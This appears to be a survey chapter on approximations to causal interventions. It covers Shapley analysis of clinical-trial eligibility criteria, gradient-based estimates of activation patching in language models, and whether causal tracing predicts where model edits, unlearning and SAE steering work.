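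Dropping criteria one at a time can also mislead. If two criteria exclude the same patients, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both might change the ratio a lot. It is therefore safest to calculate the ratio for the final list as well.

Liu and colleagues did this, and their main result depends on it rather than on the Shapley values. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that with the shorter lists, the number of eligible patients doubled and the hazard ratio fell by 0.05 on average. (*The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* mistakenly reports the change in hazard ratio as a rise.) The claim about single criteria may also be right. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* says the study found little variation in hazard ratios between combinations of criteria. If every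 combination gave nearly the same ratio, no criterion could have a large effect in any of them, so there would be no large effects to cancel each other out.

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because a criterion has only two values, applied or not applied. They prove the theorem for continuous features and expect it to extend to features with more than a few values.

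The Shapley average is still useful for dividing the list's total effect on the hazard ratio among its criteria, because Shapley values sum to that total. It is also a reasonable way to choose which criteria to examine first, especially when the designers have not yet decided on the rest of the list.

### Patient records and randomised trials

All of these hazard ratios come from health records, in which doctors chose the treatments. Even a perfect calculation of a criterion's effect on the ratio would be misleading if the ratio did not measure what the treatment does.

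*Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* makes it possible to check this. The researchers applied a modified version of the method to nine completed trials of drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, using two databases of patient records. They repeated the Shapley calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the patients to measure its uncertainty. They also used statistical weights to make the treatment groups comparable. Here are four of the nine trials in one database, with hazard ratios for the disease getting worse or the patient dying:

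| Trial | Randomised trial | Records, original criteria | Records, shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| CASTOR | 0.39 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| ELOQUENT-2 | 0.70 | 1.59 | 1.38 |
| NIMBUS | 0.48 | 1.22 | 0.91 |

The new treatment did better in all nine randomised trials. In the records, it appeared to do worse in five of the nine when using the original criteria that the database could check. Those five estimates were imprecise, but in CASTOR, ELOQUENT-2 and NIMBUS the confidence intervals for the trial and the records did not overlap. Confounding is one possible cause. The records also lacked data on many of the criteria and did not measure the disease in quite the same way as the trials.

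Dropping criteria lowered the ratio by 0.12 on average, which appears to support wider eligibility, but some of the improvement may be luck because the researchers chose the criteria and measured the improvement in the same records. Luck has more effect in small samples, and in NIMBUS the ratio for the original criteria came from only 113 patients.

Missing data can also make a criterion look harmless. About 40% of patients in this database had no score for how well they coped with daily life, and between 13% and 34% lacked particular laboratory results. The researchers counted these patients as eligible to avoid losing them, so a criterion will probably seem to have less effect than it would in a trial that tests everyone. Results for some criteria also differed between the two databases. For example, results from one supported dropping the exclusions for earlier heart or lung disease, while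 results from the other were inconclusive.

*Data-driven trial design*, a related study of asthma and chronic lung disease, tested how strong confounding would have to be to explain its results. To account for the estimated effect, an unrecorded factor would need an association with both treatment and outcome of at least fourfold in lung disease and fivefold in asthma. With the shorter lists of criteria, the estimates were also within 10% of the original trials' results. Comparing the records with randomised evidence in this way supports a causal reading much better than a Shapley value does.

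A shorter list of criteria may still have less effect on a real trial than on the records, because the software adds the newly eligible patients automatically, while in a hospital someone has to invite them. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* suggests that doctors tend to recruit younger and healthier patients whatever the criteria allow.

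## Gradient estimates used in place of interventions inside a language model

A researcher can test how an internal value in a language model affects the output by replacing that value and running the model again. Models have so many internal values that testing each one this way is difficult. Many researchers therefore calculate a gradient, which gives the output's response to a small change in each value, and use it to predict the effect of a full replacement.

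### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used a pair of prompts about cities. One gives the city as Barcelona and leaves the country blank, so the model should continue with "Spain". The other gives the city as Beijing, so the model should continue with "China". Activation patching measures how much one component of the model, such as a single neuron, contributes to the answer "Spain":

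1. Run the model on the Barcelona prompt and record an output measure. Here it is the negative log-probability of "Spain", which rises as "Spain" becomes less likely.
2. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and store every component's activation, meaning the value it computes.
3. Run the Barcelona prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its stored Beijing value and let the later layers respond.
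4. Subtract the output measure in step 1 from the one in step 3. The difference is the component's effect.

The Beijing prompt plays the same role as the reference data in SHAP. A neuron that responds only to the word "City" has the same value in both runs, so its effect is zero even if the model needs it to answer.

Step 3 takes one forward pass, a complete run of the model, for each component. A neuron counts as a separate component at each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. Testing every neuron in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, would therefore take 2.7 billion forward passes for a single pair of 1,024-token prompts.

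### Three passes for every component

Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut called attribution patching in 2022. Let $F(a)$ be the output measure on the Barcelona prompt as a function of one component's activation. Let $a$ be its Barcelona value and $a'$ its Beijing value. Activation patching measures $\Delta=F(a')-F(a)$. A Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

$$F(a')=F(a)+(a'-a)^{T}\nabla F(a)+\tfrac12(a'-a)^{T}H(a'-a)+\dots$$

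where $\nabla F$ is the gradient and $H$ holds the second derivatives, which describe curvature. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term:

$$\hat\Delta=(a'-a)^{T}\nabla F(a)$$

The estimated effect of an intervention is the new value minus the old value, times the gradient. If a neuron's activation falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and the gradient is −0.4, the estimated effect is (0.5 − 2.0) × (−0.4) = +0.6.

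Gradient estimates take less computation than interventions because a single backward pass, working back from the output, finds the gradient for every internal value. Two forward passes supply the old and new values, so three passes in total give an estimate for each of the 2.7 billion neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that the formula takes a single line of code.

The estimate is exact if the output is linear in the component from $a$ to $a'$. This is the gradient locality assumption again, but here the size of the step depends on how differently the component responds to the two prompts, and the user does not choose it. Kramár and colleagues expect the assumption to hold better for small components, such as neurons, than for whole layers, where a replacement changes much more at once.

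They patch only the components with the largest estimates. Patching reveals which of those estimates are too high, but a component whose estimate is far too low never gets tested, so they looked for the causes of these underestimates and found two.

### Saturated attention

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head compares a vector at the current position, called the query, with a vector at each available position, called the key, and converts the match scores into weights that add up to 1. If one position already has nearly all the weight, a small change to its key barely changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. The same thing happened with the very confident classifier in the section on saliency maps. Replacing that key with the Beijing key may still move the weight to another position, and attribution patching will miss this.

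The remedy is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what happens afterwards. If $w$ are the old weights and $w'$ are the weights after replacing one query or key, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\Delta=(w'-w)^{T}\nabla_{w}F$$

Applying the fix to all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. Ordinary attribution patching ranked many important keys and queries far too low on the city prompts with the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open research models. The fix accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking.

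### Cancelling paths

A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers, and these effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the path through a later layer has an effect of +2.0 and the direct path has an effect of −1.6, for a total of +0.4. If curvature makes the gradient underestimate the first path by 20%, the estimated total is 1.6 − 1.6 = 0. The component then drops to the bottom of the ranking, so researchers don't select it for patching.

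To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. The score is the sum of the absolute estimates divided by $L-1$, where $L$ is the number of layers. If the model in the example has 12 layers and the +2.0 path runs through only one of them, blocking that layer gives an estimate of −1.6. The estimate is zero when the component's own layer is blocked, and also when any of the other ten is blocked, because the two paths still cancel. The score is therefore 1.6/11, or about 0.15, which is well below the true 0.4 but enough to put the component back in the ranking.

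GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly on the city prompts. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect (compared with four times in the example above), as expected if paths were cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

AtP* combines both fixes. Kramár and colleagues tested methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, comparing how many forward passes each needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives, which included patching random groups of components, and AtP* generally did better still on single prompt pairs. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many pairs, because paths that cancel on one pair often do not cancel on another.

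These gains concern ranking only. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether the estimated effects were the right size, because they measure the important ones by patching anyway. They also suggest patching random groups of the unconfirmed components to get a statistical upper limit on the largest effect still missing. Their 2024 results therefore support using gradients to choose what to patch, but don't show that gradients can replace patching.

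### Gradients between the two runs

Integrated Gradients dealt with saturation in the inputs by averaging slopes along a line, and the same idea works inside a model. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied it to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 of them. Their method, EAP-IG, scores the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

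$$(z'_u-z_u)^{T}\;\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{v}F\!\left(s'+\tfrac{k}{m}(s-s')\right)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and the contrasting prompt, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. The vectors $s$ and $s'$ are the two prompts in numerical form, so they can be blended. An edge whose slope is zero on the original prompt can now get a high score if the slope is steep somewhere between the prompts.

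EAP-IG averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts, so it doesn't need the slope to stay constant. But it assumes that this average predicts the effect of patching one component, even though blending the prompts changes every component together. Patching changes one component directly, and the others change only in response. Averaging can correct an estimate where the curve is flat, but it can also make a correct estimate wrong. Suppose the output is $uv$, and both values are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Replacing $u$ alone changes the output by −1, which the ordinary gradient predicts exactly. EAP-IG averages the gradient while $v$ also falls to 0, so with many steps it predicts −0.5.

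On GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with the results of real patching in all six tasks, and ordinary gradient scores always had a lower correlation. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and it ranked the full set of edges less accurately. Its advantage was among the 50 or so highest-ranked edges.

Hanna and colleagues were mainly interested in circuits, small sets of edges that can perform a task by themselves. To test a circuit, they gave all the other edges their values from the contrasting prompt and measured how much of the model's performance remained. On subject-verb agreement, the circuits from ordinary gradients failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this failure. In another task, the model had to supply the name "Mary" after reading that Mary and John had gone to a shop and that John then gave some milk to someone. The circuits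 from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while those from real patching quickly passed 80%.

EAP-IG also works with an output measure for which the ordinary gradient fails. Researchers often measure how far the patched model's predictions diverge from the unpatched model's. Before any patching, this divergence is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient is zero for every component. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that tests of circuits typically use the same measure, so it makes sense to select edges with it too.

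The table compares the costs for one pair of prompts. Hanna and colleagues found that $m=5$ was enough.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 2, plus 1 for each component | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop, $L$ layers | 2 | $L+1$ |
| EAP-IG, $m$ steps | $m+1$ | $m$ |

### Attribution graphs

Another approach is to build a version of the model in which the linear assumption is true. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this by training a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers, which contain its neurons, using units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the researchers froze the attention patterns and the denominators the model uses to rescale its activations at their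 values on that prompt. They also added a correction for whatever the features failed to reproduce, so the altered model gave exactly the original output on that prompt.

In the altered model, the input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum over earlier features (and over the prompt's tokens and the corrections, which enter in the same way):

$$h_t=\sum_{s}a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Each term in the sum is the product of $a_s$, the activation of feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$, a fixed slope. Each term is also an edge in a diagram called an attribution graph, which traces the output back to the prompt. These products account for the sum exactly, but only in the altered model. Ameisen and colleagues intervened on the original model to test whether it would respond to a change in the same way.

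One test used Claude 3.5 Haiku and the sum 36 + 59. The graph showed one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had computed the last digit from 9 + 9 and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

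For a broader test, they switched off each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in the features downstream. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence the graph predicted was 0.72. The graphs therefore predicted fairly well which effects would be large, but the comparison ignored signs, so it didn't test whether they predicted the direction.

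They also made the same change in the altered and the original model and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences then grew with each layer, and the predicted size of the effect could become badly wrong.

All these tests were easier to pass than ordinary activation patching would have been, because Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in the original model too. Both the prediction and the result therefore left out any effect that works by changing where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed", since the intervention uses the same fixed weights as the graph. The informative test is whether a change in one feature has the predicted knock-on effects further along.

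Freezing attention can also leave out the part of the computation that a reader most wants to understand. In one example, the model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer to features that respond to text following the letter B, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this limitation makes the graphs essentially useless.

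### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Treating parts of the calculation as constant can improve the estimate even when the intervention lets those parts change. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with one from a modified backward pass, which treats attention weights and normalisation as constants, among other changes. It needs the same number of passes as attribution patching. The paper compares both methods with ordinary activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John, using eight models with up to 7 billion parameters.

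The largest reported improvement was for the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with the true effects rose from 0.006 with ordinary attribution patching to 0.956 with the modified version. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. GPT-2 Large is an old model, and Kramár and colleagues expected gradients to do worst on whole layers. But a model has few layers, so on short prompts a researcher usually has enough compute to patch them directly.

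Smaller components, such as single attention heads, are harder to test exhaustively. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors of gradient estimates in models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The three tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, continuing a range of years with a later year, and completing a factual statement.

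| Model | Names | Years | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1 | 44.1 | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 35.7 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | – | 41.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 7.4 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 19.5 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8 |

The errors do not shrink steadily as models grow, and they are largest for facts in every model with a reported figure for facts. The kind of replacement probably explains part of why facts have the largest errors, because the contrasting prompts for facts contained a random word, while those for names only swapped one name for another. It cannot explain all of it, because the prompts about years also contained a random word and had smaller errors.

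Zhang and Wang attribute most of attribution patching's error to the curvature term it drops, $\tfrac12(a'-a)^{T}H(a'-a)$. This curvature comes from the whole network after the component. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost unrelated, so a correction based only on the component's own curvature made the estimates worse. The comparison did not include AtP*, which recalculates the attention weights exactly and so does not depend on their curvature.

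Adding the missing second-order term to the estimate reduced the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 19.8% to 8.4% on names, but only from 53.2% to 50.5% on facts. For Pythia-410M on names, it raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, because the replacement was too large a step for a second-order approximation. Dividing the step into five parts reduced the error to 18.0%.

Zhang and Wang also tried averaging the gradient at ten points along each head's own path from $a$ to $a'$, with the rest of the model responding normally. Unlike EAP-IG, this method must approach the true effect as the number of points increases. Yet its error for facts in Gemma-2-2B was 40.6%, almost the same as with the five-part correction. Either the output changes very abruptly between the points, or something besides curvature contributes to the measured error. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the averaging would take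 about 25 days of GPU time per task.

Errors of this size can change which components a researcher studies. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect on the names task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. To find such cases, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate. They flag an estimate if this ratio is above 0.3, and for this head it was 1.32. In Pythia-410M, 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half were flagged, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

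Computing the curvature term takes one forward and two backward passes for each component. Patching the component takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer, so it is the better way to check a component whose estimate looks doubtful.

Results from one model may also not hold in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found no significant correlation between them (0.089). When the researchers altered directions in the instructions, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect than for any other alteration they tried, but activation patching showed a negative effect.

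Patching a small sample of components can improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. They therefore patch a representative sample and add its median error to every estimate they have not checked. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this gave errors 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. The method also helped on larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

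The estimates for the same components also tend to be wrong in the same direction from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many prompts does not remove the error. Zhang and colleagues measured these recurring errors on one set of prompts and used them to correct the average effects on new prompts for the same task. On a fact-completion task, the correction reduced the error by 75% to 79% in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They estimate that the method saves more computation than the initial measurements require within a few thousand prompts.

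## Fact-location results used to choose where to change a language model

Activation patching measures the exact effect of changing one internal value, but the change lasts for only one run of the model. Developers often want a permanent change, such as correcting an outdated fact, so they have to decide which of the model's weights to rewrite. Some editing methods use patching results to choose the weights, assuming that the place that carries a fact is the best place to change it.

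### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the internal states a model needs to recall a fact. It compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numerical form of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer identify it, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
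3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean state, at one token and one layer, and let the later layers respond.

The tracing effect of a state is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15 for the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points.

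States just before the prediction also had large effects, which was expected because the answer has to be there by then. The effect at the end of the subject's name was new. Most of it came from the MLP layers, whose outputs there had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When Meng and colleagues held the MLP layers at their corrupted values, restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

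### From tracing to editing

To test this, they built an editing method called ROME, which rewrites one MLP layer. It treats the layer's second weight matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key, representing the subject, into a value, representing what the model knows about it. ROME finds the key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix to

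$$\hat W = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat Wk_*=v_*$, so the key now retrieves the new value. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys of ordinary text and limits the disturbance to other memories.

When ROME was tested on CounterFact, a set of false statements for testing edits, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases for the original prompts and 96.4% for paraphrases. On average, editing worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, roughly where the tracing effects were largest. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that facts are stored in those layers.

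MEMIT, the successor to ROME, edits thousands of facts at once. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) ran causal tracing on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They chose to edit layers 3 to 8 because the tracing effects there depended heavily on the MLPs. MEMIT spreads each edit over all six layers. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time.

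### Fact by fact, tracing does not predict editing

Both papers compared averages. If the assumption is right, it should also hold for individual facts. For example, a fact with a large tracing effect at layer 17 should be easier to change there than a fact without one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect was largest outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit.

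They expressed the tracing effect as a fraction of the probability lost to the noise. In one of their examples, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. A restored state that raised it to 0.462 would therefore have an effect of 0.5. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and used the token with the largest effect. Their main measure of editing success was the rewrite score:

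$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer})-p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1-p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

They edited each fact with ROME at nine of the 28 layers, one at a time. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing placed there. At most other layers it was close to zero. They then calculated how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained:

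| Factor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, tracing explains only 0.1 percentage points more of the variance in ROME's score. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance is probably between the last layer and the rest. That would leave little for tracing to explain, which makes the small gain less striking.

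The scores on paraphrased prompts are a better test because the layer explains only 27.9% of their variance, which leaves plenty of room for tracing to help. Tracing explains 0.1% by itself and adds only 2.4 percentage points when combined with the layer, for a total of 30.3%. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second data set, and for a method that sets internal values to zero instead of restoring them. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

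### Four other editing tasks

Perhaps the location of an old fact is irrelevant to inserting a new one but useful for some other change. Hase and colleagues tried four variations on the original task, which they call Error Injection:

- Tracing Reversal teaches the model to give the answer it gave in the corrupted run.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of the right answer.
- Fact Amplification raises the probability of the right answer.
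- Fact Forcing also raises the probability of the right answer, but with noise added to the subject, as in causal tracing.

The experiments used ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, which adjust the weights by ordinary training but limit how far each weight can move. The table shows the results for ROME and for fine-tuning five layers. Each cell gives the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that the layer explains, followed by the percentage points that tracing adds.

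| Task | ROME | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 94.7 + 0.1 | 77.5 + 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | 29.4 + 1.5 | 75.1 + 0.1 |
| Fact Erasure | 85.7 + 0.0 | 69.8 + 0.2 |
| Fact Amplification | 88.0 + 0.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 42.2 + 0.3 | 63.4 + 3.2 |

Tracing helped most with Fact Forcing, the task that copies tracing's own set-up. Fact Forcing and Fact Amplification have the same goal and differ only in the noise, so the noisy input probably accounts for the improvement. But the improvement appeared only with fine-tuning, and even then the choice of layer mattered about 20 times as much as the tracing results. Fact Forcing also has little practical use, since nobody needs a model to recognise a subject from noise.

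### Why the two come apart

Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing and editing involve different questions. Tracing finds where information about a fact is present as the model processes a prompt, while editing requires knowing where a change to the weights would best alter the output. They propose that many layers could store a fact, and that some happen to do so.

This can happen because each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Suppose layer 10 adds 3 points to the score for "Seattle" and no other layer adds anything. Tracing would correctly identify layer 10. But an edit that adds 5 points for "Paris" would change the answer whether it was made at layer 5, 10 or 15, because the model outputs the city with the higher total. Real layers are less interchangeable than this, since later ones depend on what they receive from earlier ones.

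Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, tracing a fact to one of those layers would be no reason to edit that layer rather than its neighbours. It is unclear how far the conjecture extends. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT, an earlier language model, as showing that changing the order of layers makes little difference, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study as showing that it does great damage.

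Causal tracing can still be useful for editing. It helped identify the last token of the subject as a place to edit, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens. But tracing failed as a way to choose which layer to edit.

It is also unsafe to infer a fact's location from a successful edit, because an edit can control a behaviour from a place that shows little sign of representing it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested this inference on truthfulness. The researchers picked 24 attention heads at random and searched for the best possible edit to each one alone. For five of the heads, editing that head alone worked as well as editing the 16 heads in the original set-up. Yet none of the five had high probing accuracy, meaning that a simple classifier could not reliably read truthfulness from its activations.

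### When location helps with removal

All the results so far judge an edit mainly by the model's output afterwards. Location could matter more for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge permanently. In the "Seattle" example, a developer could also erase the answer by subtracting 3 points at layer 15, but layer 10 would still supply the fact, so a differently worded question or a little more training might bring the answer back.

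In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that localisation helped in choosing where to edit a model, but only when it looked for the stage at which the model retrieves a fact. They compared this approach with methods that measure a component's effect on the output, including causal tracing, using facts about which sports athletes play. To find the retrieval stage, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and chose the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only the components that each method identified to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

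Editing the retrieval layers had two advantages:

- The new answers carried over to multiple-choice questions much more often, by a margin of over 40 percentage points.
- The old answers were harder to bring back. When the researchers retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes, the models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers for the other half after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the retrieval layers.

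Classifiers could still recover nearly all the original sports from the early layers of models edited at locations chosen by causal tracing. Guo and colleagues suggest that methods based on output effects tend to select the components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, so the edits leave the fact in place. They agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, since edits guided by output effects were often no better than updating the whole model.

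This advantage did not hold when the task was to make the model associate every player of one sport with golf, where most ways of choosing components did about equally well. On CounterFact, editing the retrieval layers also carried over best to multiple-choice questions, but the relearning test did not distinguish the methods because none of the edited models relearned the facts. Finding the retrieval layers required manual analysis for each data set.

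Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so a failed edit could mean either that location doesn't matter for editing or that the method found the wrong location. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing the location in advance. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The task was then to make the models forget the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

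The researchers scored unlearning methods by the probability that a weight holding the unwanted details shows more sign of editing than one that doesn't hold them, so guessing would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored only 0.515, even though it removed the details from the model's answers almost completely. A simple method that was given the right weights unsurprisingly scored higher, at 0.915. Models edited with this method also leaked the fewest email addresses when the researchers retrained them on other personal details and questioned them repeatedly.

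This is good evidence that knowing the location can help, but it has limits. The informed method also used a different training objective from the others, so location may not explain the whole difference. For phone and driver's-licence numbers, it resisted the attack no better than the best existing method. Scattering each group's details over random weights in nearly every layer also makes them unusually hard to find. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge in ordinary models may not have such a definite location.

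*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. With all three methods tested, models that represented the unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately lost less of the wanted knowledge. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns that further training can change which components matter, so a location found beforehand may be out of date by the end. It found that gradient-based methods better predicted which components would matter later.

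Developers can also test the choice of layers directly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B for its edits, but it also ran MEMIT on eight ranges of layers, with the same 1,000 facts for each. The MEMIT test is more relevant to choosing where to edit because it measures how well the edits work.

### Features that detect and features that steer

Researchers make a similar inference when they steer a model, which means changing its activations as it writes so that the text reflects a chosen concept more strongly. Many take the concept from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has a direction, and amplifying the feature adds more of that direction to the activations.

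A feature that detects a word in the input doesn't necessarily make the model produce that word. People usually name a feature after the text that activates it, so they call one that responds to mentions of hair a hair feature and expect that amplifying it will make the model write about hair. This resembles the mistake with causal tracing. In both cases, the model contains the information at that point, but changing the model there may not have the intended effect.

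Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. For each feature, they first list the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly which also appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and measure the change in

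$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, $r$ is its rank among all possible next tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The score is high if amplifying the feature makes the model likely to produce a token from the list.

They scored 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the first half of the layers, most features had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Few features scored highly on both. Two features from the smaller model illustrate the difference:

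| Feature's top token | Layer | Input score | Output score | Effect of amplifying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "primary" | 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 | No relevant change at first, then "school school school" |
| "hair" | 22 | 0 | 0.81 | A fluent sentence about a girl's hair |

Amplifying the "primary" feature strongly enough does affect the output, but the model then continues with "school", as if "primary" were the last word of its input. The "hair" feature has an input score of zero, so the text that activates it would never have suggested that name.

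Choosing features by output score improved steering, though part of the evidence is circular. In one test, Arad and colleagues counted how often the generated text contained tokens from the feature's list, which is the same list that defines the output score. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods, is a more independent test because a language model judges whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. These are combined scores for Gemma-2-9B, where higher is better:

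| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original *AxBench* result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

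Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original result. Compared with their own repeat of the original experiment, choosing features by output score raised the result by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The last row also leaves out every concept whose feature had a low output score, so a user who wants one of those concepts gets no benefit. Asking the model for the concept still worked about twice as well.

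*Steering LLMs?* (2026) also disputes SAEs' poor results on *AxBench* and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It treats SAE features as linear probes without known labels. On that view, someone still has to find out what a feature represents before steering with it.

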